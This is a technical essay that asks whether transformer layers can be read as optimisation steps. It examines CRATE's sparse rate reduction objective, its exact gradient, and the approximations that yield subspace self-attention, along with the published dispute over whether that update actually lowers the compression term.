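# Transformer blocks as gradient-descent steps: white-box transformers and what they establish

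## Transformer blocks, unrolled algorithms and the claims at issue

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks, that all have the same structure. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design, and most language models and many image models now use it. Engineers arrived at its parts largely by experiment, and several research groups have since tried to derive them. These groups write down an objective, a number that scores the vectors inside the network, and design each layer to carry out one step of an algorithm that improves the score. The best-known result is CRATE, which *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) builds from an objective that rewards compressed and sparse vectors. The paper calls the network a "white box" because each operation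 in it has a stated mathematical purpose.

Such a derivation concerns the form of a layer, but most of the interesting claims are about what a trained network does, so what the derivation establishes is less clear than it looks.

### The standard block

A block takes a matrix Z, with one column of d numbers per token, and returns a matrix of the same shape. A token is roughly a word in a language model and a patch in an image model. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) write out the full computation in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*.

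Attention comes first, and it moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads working side by side. In head k, a query matrix Qₖ, a key matrix Kₖ and a value matrix Vₖ each map a token to a shorter vector of length p. The head takes the dot product of every key with every query, divides by √p and applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights summing to one. Each token then receives an average of all the value vectors under its own weights, and an output matrix Oₖ maps that average back to length d:

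Aₖ = softmax((KₖZ)ᵀ(QₖZ) / √p)

Attn(Z) = Σₖ OₖVₖZAₖ

Many accounts describe multi-head attention as concatenating the head outputs and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. The sum over heads is the same computation, and the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) defines multi-head attention as that sum.

The other half of the block is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which treats each token separately. It has two weight matrices with a non-linearity between them:

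MLP(Z) = W₂ ReLU(W₁Z + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. Two further ingredients hold the halves together. A residual connection adds the output of each half to its input instead of replacing the input. Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts from each token the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In the "pre-norm" arrangement the whole block is

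Z′ = Z + Attn(LN(Z))

Z″ = Z′ + MLP(LN(Z′))

The original "post-norm" design normalises after each addition instead.

Each half of the block adds a correction to Z, much as gradient descent adds corrections to a current estimate. This resemblance makes an optimisation reading appealing, but every network with residual connections shares it. A correction is a gradient step only if it is the gradient of some function of Z, and most corrections are not. In the linear case, for example, Z + MZ is a plain gradient step only if M is symmetric. Nothing in a standard block makes its separate query, key, value and output matrices satisfy a condition of this kind, so the derivations tend to rely on weight tying, which forces two weight matrices to be equal or to be transposes of each other.

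### Gradient, proximal and alternating steps

Suppose the aim is to make a function E(z) small. Its gradient ∇E(z) points in the direction of steepest increase, so a gradient step goes the other way:

z ← z − μ∇E(z)

The number μ is the step size. If E is smooth and μ is small enough relative to the curvature of E, the step cannot raise E. A larger μ can make the step overshoot and raise E. For example, if E(z) = ½az² for a single number z and a > 0, the step multiplies z by 1 − μa. When μa is ½, z halves and E falls to a quarter of its value. When μa is 3, z becomes −2z and E quadruples, even though the update is still an exact gradient step on E.

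Many objectives combine a data term, which rewards fit, with a regulariser, which rewards simplicity. Sparse coding is the example that matters here. Given an input x and a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are basic patterns, it looks for a code z that rebuilds x from few patterns:

E(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, a tractable substitute for the number of nonzero entries. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso. The data term is smooth, but the regulariser has no gradient where any entry of z is zero.

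A proximal step avoids differentiating the ℓ1 norm at its corner. It first takes a gradient step on the data term alone, which gives a point y. It then moves to the point u that minimises ½‖u − y‖² + μλ‖u‖₁, a compromise between staying near y and keeping the regulariser low. The solution is given by soft thresholding, which moves each entry towards zero by μλ and sets any entry smaller than μλ in magnitude to exactly zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the entries 2, 0.3 and −1 become 1.5, 0 and −0.5. If the code must also be non-negative, the rule becomes ReLU(y − μλ), which is the MLP's non-linearity with a negative offset. Repeating the gradient and thresholding steps gives the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA).

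Textbook alternating minimisation applies to an objective with two groups of variables. The algorithm improves one group while holding the other fixed, then swaps, and neither half-step can raise the objective. Yu and colleagues use the term more loosely. In CRATE, the attention step works on one term of the objective and the next step works on the remaining terms, but both change the same matrix Z. A half-step that improves the terms it works on may therefore worsen the others, so success at both half-steps does not show that the objective as a whole has improved.

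### How an iteration becomes a layer

ISTA's update for sparse coding is

z ← h(z − (1/L)Dᵀ(Dz − x))

where h is soft thresholding at λ/L and L is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which keeps the step safely small. Multiplying out gives

z ← h(Wx + Sz), with W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L

Like a neural-network layer, each ISTA step applies a linear map followed by an entrywise non-linearity. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) stopped ISTA after a fixed number of steps, treated each step as a layer, and trained W, S and the thresholds instead of calculating them from D. They called the resulting network LISTA, for learned ISTA. They trained it on small image patches paired with optimal codes that a conventional solver had already found, using the squared distance between the network's code and the optimal one as the loss.

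LISTA needed far fewer steps than FISTA, an accelerated ISTA with calculated matrices. For codes with 100 entries, one LISTA step left an error of 1.50 and seven left 0.52. One FISTA step left an error of 21, and FISTA needed 18 steps to match one LISTA step. With 400 entries, it needed 35. The learned weights can do this because they only have to work on inputs that resemble the training patches. However, Gregor and LeCun warn that LISTA, unlike ISTA, is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal code if it runs for more steps than it had in training.

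Unrolling is the general name for this construction. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in *Algorithm Unrolling*, describe it as mapping each iteration of an algorithm to one layer, stacking a finite number of layers, and training the algorithm's parameters end to end. LISTA used the same W and S in every layer, but later networks often give each layer its own matrices. Monga and colleagues say this departs slightly from the original algorithm but may improve performance a good deal.

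Letting the objective's parameters vary by layer matters for the question of what the network optimises. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Unfolding* that each layer may then follow a different objective. Unless something ties those objectives to a single underlying problem, they regard the network's interpretability as structural rather than global, because every layer looks like an optimisation step but the stack as a whole need not solve any problem. They cite the derivation from sparse rate reduction, CRATE's objective, as an example of how learning an objective's parameters leads to something like a transformer. CRATE does learn separate parameters for every layer.

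LISTA also differs from a transformer in that it feeds the input x into every layer, so each step can compare its code with x. In a standard transformer, the input only sets the starting value of Z, so an objective for the blocks has to score the tokens without a fixed x to compare them with.

*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) proves that a LISTA layer that leaves every Lasso solution unchanged must be an ISTA step on the original objective, with only the step size left to learn. Specifically, if the layer replaces Dᵀ in the gradient with a learned matrix Wᵀ and has a learned step size α and a learned threshold βλ, then (α/β)W = D. It follows that if the layers' parameters converge with depth and the outputs converge uniformly to Lasso solutions, the late layers must approach ISTA steps. A 40-layer network trained on a small problem behaved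 this way. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) had established a related necessary condition, a partial coupling between the two matrices in each layer.

Both results assume convergence and deduce what the weights must look like, but neither shows that training will produce convergence. Ablin and colleagues could rely on it because they used the Lasso objective itself as the training loss, which directly rewarded descent on that objective. They stress that this differs critically from the more common practice of training a network to match given codes. Ordinary transformer training also lacks a loss that directly rewards this kind of descent.

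### Training and the forward pass

Two optimisations are in play here, and the literature's vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. Training changes the weights θ to lower a task loss ℓ, such as the error in predicting the next word:

θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ)

The forward pass is the computation that a network with fixed weights performs on one input. On the optimisation reading it changes the tokens, layer by layer, to lower a different function E:

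Z ← Z − κ∇E(Z; θ)

A function such as E, which maps the token representations to a single number, is called an energy function. Shlezinger and colleagues call the two processes "optimization for learning" and "optimization for inference", while Yu and colleagues call them backward "learning" and forward "optimization".

A result about one process may not apply to the other. Xiong and colleagues, for example, show that in a post-norm transformer the gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so the model needs a warm-up period of small steps. Without warm-up, their translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, against about 34 with it. These are gradients of the task loss with respect to the weights, so the finding would hold whether or not any layer lowers an energy.

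Training and the forward pass are connected through the weights θ, which training adjusts and which are also the parameters of E. Training therefore selects the function that the forward pass is supposed to descend, and selects it for its effect on the task loss. Yu and colleagues train their image classifiers with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which has no term for compression or sparsity. If a rise in E at some layer helped classification, nothing in the procedure would prevent it.

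### Four claims

"Transformers perform optimisation" can mean at least four things.

Claim 1 is that a block of a special form, typically one with tied weights, updates the token representations by approximately one step of an algorithm for optimising some objective on them.

Claim 2 is that a network of such blocks trained on an ordinary task shows layerwise descent, meaning that the objective improves from each layer to the next when evaluated with the learned weights on real inputs.

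Claim 3: Ordinary pretrained transformers, which have separate matrices and which nobody derived from an objective, do something similar across their layers.

Claim 4 is that when a prompt contains examples of a task, a trained model learns the task from them by running an optimisation algorithm, such as gradient descent, inside its forward pass.

Claims 1 to 3 are logically separate, but readers tend to accept or reject them together, perhaps because the abstract by Yu and colleagues contains versions of all three within a few sentences.

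A trained network may not behave as its derivation predicts, because the derivation holds under conditions on the weights and the step size, and usually with approximations. The quadratic example above needed no approximation, and E still quadrupled because the step was too long. According to Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, unrolled transformers trained in the usual way do not behave monotonically from layer to layer. They give two reasons. Learned parameters need not satisfy the conditions under which the update lowers the energy, and training an unrolled network nests one optimisation inside another, which the derivation of the layer ignores. Their remedy is to add constraints during training, so that each layer must cut the expected loss by a set fraction. This is the task loss, read out at every layer,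 and not an energy from which the block was derived. The remedy therefore shows that training can impose a form of descent, but not that a derived energy falls without that constraint.

Layerwise descent in a special network also would not tell us much about ordinary ones. CRATE's objective takes the network's own tied attention matrices as parameters. A standard head has four different matrices, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, should go into the formula, so somebody has to choose an objective first. Claim 3 has content only if that objective is chosen on independent grounds. Otherwise, as long as a network's representations never repeat from one layer to the next, one can always define a function of Z that takes smaller values at later layers. The task loss is one natural candidate, but in the example that Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues plot, it stayed high until the last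 few layers and spiked at the 19th. The model was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 24 layers that they trained further to classify film reviews. Some other objective might still fall smoothly in the same model.

Claim 4 differs from the other three claims more than its wording suggests. In those three, the quantity being optimised is the token matrix, and the objective measures properties such as compression. Claim 4 concerns in-context learning, which means improving at a task from examples in the prompt with the weights fixed, and the unknown is different. If the prompt lists pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the unknown might be the weight vector w of a linear predictor, and the objective might be the squared error Σᵢ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². A network could therefore compress its tokens at every layer without learning anything from the pairs, or predict well from the pairs while every proposed energy for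 its tokens increased. Even perfect predictions would not identify the algorithm, because a direct formula for least squares gives the same answer as a long run of gradient descent whenever the solution is unique.

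## The coding-rate objective and its exact gradient

CRATE derives its layers as steps on an objective, so the derivation is only as strong as the case for that objective. In the CRATE paper, Yu and colleagues start by describing how tokens should be distributed when they leave the network. Each token should lie close to one of K linear subspaces, whose dimension p is small compared with the token dimension d. Within each subspace, tokens should follow a zero-mean Gaussian distribution. The subspaces should be incoherent, meaning close to orthogonal, and most coordinates of most tokens should be zero. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, for example, patches of fur might vary along a few directions and patches of grass along a few others.

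Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) set out the group's current version of the programme in the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. They keep CRATE's objective but make wider claims for the approach. They present residual networks, convolutional networks and transformers as unrolled algorithms that compress data, and they add a version of CRATE for sequential data such as text. They also argue that the picture above agrees with two hypotheses about ordinary transformers. The linear representation hypothesis holds that token representations lie in low-dimensional subspaces that encode meaningful features, and the superposition hypothesis holds that each token is roughly a sparse combination of such features. This agreement is weak evidence about optimisation, because tokens could end up near subspaces for many reasons.

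### The coding rate

To turn the picture into a number, the group borrows an idea from data compression. Suppose that somebody wants to store N tokens, each to within an error ε. If the tokens resemble draws from a single zero-mean Gaussian, the number of bits needed per token is roughly

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + αZᵀZ), with α = d/(Nε²)

This estimate is called the coding rate, and Ma, Derksen and colleagues proposed it in 2007 as a tool for clustering. Buchanan and colleagues describe the 2007 algorithm as starting with every data point in its own cluster, repeatedly merging the two clusters that save the most bits when combined, and stopping when no merger would save any.

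The determinant is easier to read through the singular values σᵢ of Z, which measure how far the tokens extend along a set of perpendicular directions:

R(Z) = ½ Σᵢ log(1 + ασᵢ²)

Each direction the tokens occupy adds to the number of bits needed to encode them, though a direction along which they barely vary adds almost none. Because the logarithm grows slowly, stretching the tokens further along one direction adds fewer bits than spreading them along a new one. A low coding rate therefore means that the tokens are short, occupy few directions, or both. Logarithms to base 2 give R in bits, but the gradients below use the natural logarithm, which only rescales R.

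### From class labels to subspaces

Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) made the coding rate a learning objective in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, applying it to images with class labels. Each column of Z stood for a whole image. They proposed maximising the difference between the coding rate of all the images together and the average rate when each class has its own code. This difference is large when the images as a whole fill many directions but each class fills few.

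If each class has a maximum dimension and the space has room for all the classes at once, the optimal classes provably occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, as intended. If ε is also small enough, each class reaches its maximum dimension. The theorem needs a fixed scale, because the difference between the two rates grows whenever all the features grow. Giving each feature vector unit length sets this scale, as does fixing the total size of each class's features.

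Both rates are necessary. A class of fixed size takes the fewest bits to code when all its members are at the same point, and classifiers trained with cross-entropy tend towards this arrangement, which researchers call neural collapse. *ReduNet* (2021), a later paper from the same group, points out that minimising the class rates alone favours collapse. But collapse also leaves the whole collection with few directions and so a low total rate, which the first term of the objective penalises.

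In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the rate difference as the loss. When they randomly corrupted half the training labels, the network reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 60.4% when trained with cross-entropy. With a tenth of the labels corrupted, the two accuracies were almost equal. The objective was harder to use without labels. The total rate rose quickly, training stalled at a local maximum, and the team got better clusters only after rescaling the total rate so that the features first contracted and then expanded. These results support the rate difference as a training target, but they are not evidence about what layers do, because the network was a standard one and training optimised the objective by adjusting its weights.

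*Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020) turned the loss into a network, ReduNet, in which each layer takes one gradient ascent step on the rate difference. In each layer, one matrix expands the whole collection of features, and one matrix per class compresses that class. An explicit formula gives these matrices from the training features and their labels. The algorithm then moves the features, rescales each to unit length, and computes the next layer from them. Building the network doesn't require backpropagation, although backpropagation can fine-tune it. For a new image, whose class is unknown, each layer estimates the class with a softmax over how badly each class's subspace fits its features.

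ReduNet is therefore the clearest example of Claim 1 from the previous section, that a specially built block performs an optimisation step. Its update before rescaling is exactly a gradient step on the training data with the true labels. But the basic scheme sometimes needed hundreds of layers, and every layer needs matrix inverses. Yu and colleagues concede in their longer account of CRATE that ReduNet had been verified only on small datasets.

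CRATE changed two things. Its columns are tokens, and nobody supplies a class label for every patch of an image. So Yu and colleagues replaced the labels with subspaces. Each layer has K matrices U₁, …, U_K, each of size d × p with orthonormal columns, and the product UₖᵀZ gives the coordinates of every token in subspace k. The compression term adds up the coding rates of these projections:

Rᶜ(Z; U) = ½ Σₖ log det(I + γ(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)), with γ = p/(Nε²)

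CRATE also learns a separate set of matrices for each layer by backpropagation from the task loss, whereas ReduNet computes them from the features. Yu and colleagues argue that, for many different tasks, this training will fit the subspaces to the tokens that reach each layer, though the derivation does not guarantee it.

### The full objective

The complete objective, sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

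R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

where ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries and λ sets the price of each. In practice the ℓ1 norm usually takes its place. The first term rewards tokens that collectively fill many directions. The second rewards tokens that need few bits inside the given subspaces. The negative of the whole expression serves as an energy function in the sense of the previous section.

Rotating the tokens and the subspaces together changes neither R nor Rᶜ, so the two rates cannot single out representations that line up with the coordinate axes. Yu and colleagues therefore add a sparsity penalty, which can single them out by counting nonzero entries.

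A small example shows how the terms interact. Two tokens of length 1 lie in the plane, the subspaces are the two coordinate axes, and ε² = ½, so α = 2 and γ = 1. The rates are in bits.

| The two tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Nonzero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 4 |

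The first two rows show why the objective must include R. Rᶜ alone ranks two identical tokens above one token on each axis, and it would rank two zero vectors above both. Subtracting Rᶜ from R reverses the order.

The third row fits the theory less well. Each of its tokens is split evenly between the two subspaces, which the theory's picture rules out, yet both rates equal those of the first row. This is possible because R and Rᶜ depend on the tokens only through the matrix ZZᵀ, a sum over all of them, and one can mix tokens with one another without changing that sum. With class labels this cannot happen, because the labels determine which columns enter each rate. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that projections onto the subspaces act as implicit labels. They do if each token already belongs to one of several nearly orthogonal subspaces, but the two rates do not enforce that condition. In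 the example, only the sparsity penalty separates the first row from the third, so the penalty matters more than the rotation argument implies.

### Deriving the gradient

CRATE's attention step works on Rᶜ alone. To find the exact gradient, take one subspace and write P = UₖᵀZ for the projected tokens and M = I + γPᵀP for the matrix inside the determinant. A small change dM changes log det M by tr(M⁻¹dM), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Here

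dM = γ(dPᵀP + PᵀdP)

Since M is symmetric, the two parts contribute equally, and ½ log det M changes by γ tr(M⁻¹PᵀdP). The gradient with respect to P is therefore γPM⁻¹. Multiplying by Uₖ carries it back to the original d dimensions, and summing over the subspaces gives

∇Rᶜ(Z) = γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ (I + γ(UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))⁻¹

This expression is exact, but computing it requires K matrix inverses at every layer, so Yu and colleagues replace it with the softmax formula that makes CRATE resemble a transformer.

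Within each subspace, the gradient keeps the singular directions of P and replaces each singular value s with γs/(1 + γs²). For example, γ = 1 corresponds to ε² = p/N, the choice Buchanan and colleagues call practical. In one dimension, the gradient at s is then s/(1 + s²), which peaks at 0.5 when s = 1 and equals 0.4 at both s = 0.5 and s = 2. A descent step of size 0.1 therefore reduces 0.5 to 0.46 and 2 to 1.96.

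A small exact gradient step on Rᶜ shrinks both values, as it would any positive singular value, because the gradient is positive whenever s is. Weak directions shrink proportionally faster, here by 8% against 2%, so repeated steps compress the tokens by gradually flattening them onto the directions where they already vary most. With enough steps and nothing to oppose them, every singular value would tend to zero.

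Including R in the objective can reverse the direction of the update. In the example with one token on each axis, let both tokens have length s instead of 1. The gradient of R along each axis is then 2s/(1 + 2s²), which is 0.67 at s = 0.5 and 0.44 at s = 2. Both values exceed the gradient of Rᶜ, which is 0.4 at either length, so ascent on R − Rᶜ would lengthen the tokens, while descent on Rᶜ alone shortens them. Rescaling the tokens afterwards would cancel either change. Without rescaling, the attention step works against the full objective, and CRATE has to rely on the second half of the block to compensate. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) instead leaves the expansion term to the training loss, and its layers minimise only Rᶜ and the sparsity penalty.

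The formula also shows that Rᶜ does not measure distance from the subspaces. Yu and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the bits needed to code the tokens, which assumes that the tokens lie in the subspaces. The gradient contains only vectors of the form UₖUₖᵀz, so if part of a token is perpendicular to every subspace, that part adds nothing to Rᶜ and a gradient step leaves it unchanged. If the subspaces together span the whole space, no token has such a part, but then Rᶜ penalizes components in every direction.

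### The gradient as a regression residual

*ReduNet* gives its own version of this gradient a statistical reading, which carries over to CRATE. Let pᵢ be the projection of token i onto subspace k, and try to predict it as a weighted combination Pq of all the projected tokens. Ridge regression chooses the weights q that minimise

γ‖pᵢ − Pq‖² + ‖q‖²

where the second term discourages large weights. If q* is the solution, then column i of PM⁻¹ is exactly pᵢ − Pq*, the part of the token that the prediction misses. Apart from the factor γ, subspace k's contribution to the gradient is this residual, and a descent step subtracts a fraction of it. Tokens lose what the rest of the collection cannot account for and keep what it can.

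The one-dimensional numbers fit this reading. Ridge regression predicts 1.6 for a lone token at 2 but only 0.1 for a lone token at 0.5, because the penalty on the weights matters more when the data are small. The residual is 0.4 in both cases.

This regression includes the token among its own predictors, whereas Yu and colleagues approximate it as a regression of each token on the others. Leaving the token out only makes the residual longer and does not change its direction.

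A more consequential fact follows from the matrix identity

P(I + γPᵀP)⁻¹ = (I + γPPᵀ)⁻¹P

The left side appears to mix tokens with weights that depend on each pair, as attention does. The right side multiplies every token by the same p × p matrix, so in the exact step, tokens within a subspace affect one another only through the total PPᵀ. ReduNet could use labels to restrict each regression to a single class. CRATE has no labels, and Yu and colleagues add softmax so that each token draws mainly on tokens similar to itself. This token-specific weighting is therefore an addition to the gradient and needs its own justification.

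### Denoising a single token

Yu and colleagues also reach an attention-like formula by a second route, which does not involve the coding rate. Suppose that a clean token z comes from a mixture of K zero-mean Gaussians, each confined to its own subspace, and that one observes only x = z + σw, where w is standard Gaussian noise. The best guess of z in terms of mean squared error is the conditional average E[z | x]. Tweedie's formula, a standard result in statistics, expresses it through the density q of the noisy tokens:

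E[z | x] = x + σ²∇log q(x)

The correction moves x towards places where noisy tokens are more common.

For a mixture of Gaussians this gradient has a closed form. It is a weighted sum with one term per subspace, and the weights are the probabilities that x came from each. Two assumptions simplify it. The first is that the noise is small compared with the spread of tokens inside each subspace. Under that assumption, term k keeps the part of x inside subspace k and removes the rest, so that it contributes UₖUₖᵀx to the estimate. The second is that πₖ det(Σₖ + σ²I)^(−1/2) has the same value for every k, where πₖ is the share of tokens from subspace k and Σₖ is their covariance. This holds, for example, when all the subspaces have equal shares and equal spreads. It removes any prior preference between subspaces, so the weights depend only on how much of x lies in each:

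E[z | x] ≈ Σₖ wₖUₖUₖᵀx, with w = softmax(‖U₁ᵀx‖²/(2σ²), …, ‖U_Kᵀx‖²/(2σ²))

For example, let the two axes of the plane be the subspaces and let σ = 0.3. The noisy token (1, 0.2) gets a weight of 0.995 on the first axis, and the estimate is about (0.995, 0.001), which almost eliminates the stray second coordinate. Yu and colleagues present the formula as an approximation. They expect that it could become exact in the limit of vanishing noise but do not prove this.

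The formula has a softmax and K parallel projections that resemble attention heads, with a single matrix Uₖ serving as query, key and value in each. However, it describes one token in isolation, and its softmax runs over subspaces, whereas attention's softmax runs over tokens. With only one token, attention's softmax would have a single entry, equal to 1.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that for one token, with γ = 1 and a step size of 1, CRATE's attention operator matches the denoiser except that it adds the heads together linearly. They call the difference minor. But the operator returns Σₖ UₖUₖᵀx, which equals x when the subspaces are orthogonal and fill the space, so in that case the difference accounts for all of the denoising. In the example, the operator would return (1, 0.2), with the noise intact.

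Their longer paper goes further and describes compression and small-noise denoising as equivalent "up to scaling factors". Those factors matter a good deal for the exact gradient, because a step on Rᶜ shortens a token that already lies in its subspace, whereas the denoiser barely moves it. The denoising argument gives a good reason to use softmax for choosing among heads, but no reason to use it for the weights between tokens.

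## From the exact gradient to attention, and the dispute over its sign

A step along the exact gradient of Rᶜ does not look much like attention. Yu and colleagues derive an attention-like layer from it using three approximations in an appendix to the CRATE paper and a fourth where they write down the finished layer. They conclude that the gradient step "nearly exactly recovers the common multi-head attention mechanism". Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, argue that the finished layer moves Rᶜ in the wrong direction.

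### The attention operator

For each subspace k, let

Cₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ)

This N × N matrix holds the dot product of every pair of tokens after projection onto the subspace, and Yu and colleagues call it an auto-correlation. Their derivation ends in an operator named multi-head subspace self-attention, or MSSA:

MSSA(Z) = γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ softmax(Cₖ)

The softmax acts on each column. In the terms of a standard attention head, Uₖᵀ serves as the query, key and value matrix all at once, and Uₖ serves as the output matrix, so each head has one matrix instead of four. Yu and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton had suggested making the query, key and value matrices equal, and they regard their derivation as a mathematical confirmation. The confirmation is only as good as the steps that lead from a gradient step with step size κ,

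Z − κ∇Rᶜ(Z)

to the layer in CRATE,

Z + MSSA(Z)

### Truncating the inverse

The inverse in the gradient has a series expansion, the matrix version of 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − …:

(I + γCₖ)⁻¹ = I − γCₖ + γ²Cₖ² − …

Yu and colleagues keep the first two terms, which gives

∇Rᶜ(Z) ≈ γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ − γ² Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZCₖ

The series converges only if γ times the largest eigenvalue of Cₖ is below 1. Along an eigenvector of Cₖ with eigenvalue x/γ, the exact gradient has the factor 1/(1 + x) and the truncated gradient has the factor 1 − x. At x = 0.1 these are 0.91 and 0.90. At x = 1 they are 0.5 and 0, and for any larger x the truncated gradient has the wrong sign along that eigenvector.

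With a single token at distance s along a one-dimensional subspace and γ = 1, as before, x = s². At s = 0.5 the truncated gradient is 0.375 and the exact one is 0.4. At s = 2 the truncated gradient is −6, while the exact one is still 0.4. A descent step using the truncated gradient would then lengthen the token when it should shorten it.

Whether real tokens meet the condition depends on their length, their number and how similar they are. Yu and colleagues assume tokens of unit length, but with γ = 1, two identical tokens in one subspace still give Cₖ an eigenvalue of 2, and thirty nearly identical patches of sky would give it one of about 30. The condition also becomes harder to meet as compression succeeds, because tokens of fixed length give Cₖ a larger top eigenvalue when they concentrate in fewer directions.

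In their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues concede that the truncation is meaningful only when Z has a small norm, and suggest that layer normalisation can keep the norm small. That is doubtful, because a layer-normalised token of 384 numbers has a length of about 19.6 unless the learned scale shrinks it.

They also point out that the correlation matrix can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer, even if every token is normalised, whereas the exact gradient does not. Their own choice of ε contributes to the problem, because setting ε² = p/N keeps γ at 1 for sequences of any length. With a fixed ε, γ would fall as N rose, which would offset the growth.

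### From correlations to softmax weights

The next step replaces Cₖ with softmax(Cₖ). Yu and colleagues want each token to draw on others from its own subspace, and they use the softmax to estimate which tokens belong to it. Buchanan and colleagues add the practical reason that the attention term no longer grows with sequence length, because each column of softmax weights sums to 1. They present the replacement as a switch to a different measure of similarity.

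These are reasons to prefer another update, but they don't bound the error of the substitution. The entries of the two matrices are usually not close. Cₖ has a negative entry wherever two projected tokens point away from each other, while softmax weights are always positive.

The softmax estimates membership well when dot products within a group exceed those between groups by a wide margin. A margin of 5 makes one weight about 150 times another. Margins this large require long tokens, which the truncation rules out. If γ = 1 and the series converges, every projected token is shorter than 1, so all the dot products lie between −1 and 1 and no weight in a column can exceed another by more than a factor of e², about 7.4. Averaging 196 tokens with such weights gives a result not far from their plain average. The truncation and the softmax therefore cannot both be accurate at γ = 1. A smaller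 γ would allow longer tokens, but the attention term in the gradient has a factor of γ² and the other term a factor of γ, so attention would then contribute little.

The softmax removes the worst effect of the truncation. When there is only one token, its softmax weight is 1, so at γ = 1 its approximate gradient is s − s = 0 whatever its length, whereas a step along the exact gradient would still shrink the token.

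### Making room for the residual connection

The third approximation replaces Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ by Z. This is exact if the subspaces are mutually orthogonal and together fill the space, as Buchanan and colleagues assume. It is nearly exact if every token lies close to one of several nearly orthogonal subspaces, which is the assumption in the CRATE paper. It fails if tokens extend into a part of the space that the subspaces don't cover, because the exact gradient leaves that part of the tokens unchanged and the approximation shrinks it. It also fails if two heads learn the same subspace, which the sum then counts twice. This is the mildest of the four approximations, since a network with Kp = d can satisfy it exactly.

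The step now reads

(1 − κγ)Z + κγ MSSA(Z)

With γ = 1 and κ between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the tokens and the attention output. Each token moves partway towards a blend of the tokens that resemble it, which is a reasonable description of denoising.

In Yu and colleagues' layer, both coefficients are 1. A small κγ would justify a coefficient of 1 on Z, but then the coefficient on MSSA would be close to 0, so no step size produces the layer. A small step also doesn't make the omitted term, −κγZ, negligible, because the attention term shrinks with it. Yu and colleagues do not explain the change where they introduce the layer, and Buchanan and colleagues print both formulas within a few pages of each other. The textbook's derivation of a version of CRATE for text keeps the factor 1 − κγ.

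For the single token, the gradient changes as follows. The third approximation is exact here, so it has no row.

| Gradient for one token, γ = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| With the inverse truncated | 0.375 | −6 |
| With softmax weights as well | 0 | 0 |
| With the first term dropped as well | −0.5 | −2 |

A negative gradient means that a descent step increases s. Without the first term, the gradient is negative at every length. Removing the softmax would make the remaining term −s³, which is also negative for every positive s, so the softmax is not the cause.

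### The sign argument

Hu and colleagues make the same point for any number of tokens. Let λ stand for an eigenvalue of I + γCₖ, which is always at least 1. Rᶜ is half the sum of log λ over all the eigenvalues and all the subspaces, and

log λ ≥ (λ − 1) − ½(λ − 1)²

Truncation gives a lower bound on Rᶜ, and the truncated gradient is exactly the gradient of that bound. Descent on the bound's linear part lowers the eigenvalues, while descent on its squared part, which has a minus sign, raises them. CRATE's layer omits the linear part, so only the upward push remains, and Rᶜ increases as the eigenvalues grow.

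They then tested the update by itself in a stack of 12 attention-only layers with random orthonormal subspaces, six heads, γ = 1 and a step size of 1. The input was 196 random Gaussian tokens of dimension 384. At each layer they computed Rᶜ before and after the update, using that layer's own subspaces both times. Rᶜ rose at every layer, although Yu and colleagues designed the update to reduce it.

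The experiment used no training or normalisation, and a rough calculation suggests that the lack of normalisation matters. If the starting entries had variance 1 and the six subspaces were mutually orthogonal, each projected token would have a squared length of about 64, while its dot product with another token would typically have a magnitude of about 8. The softmax would then put almost all the weight on the token itself, so MSSA would return almost exactly Z and the layer would roughly double every token. Doubling the tokens raises Rᶜ however attention arranges them. On these assumptions, the experiment shows that the update makes the tokens larger but provides little evidence about whether it gathers them together.

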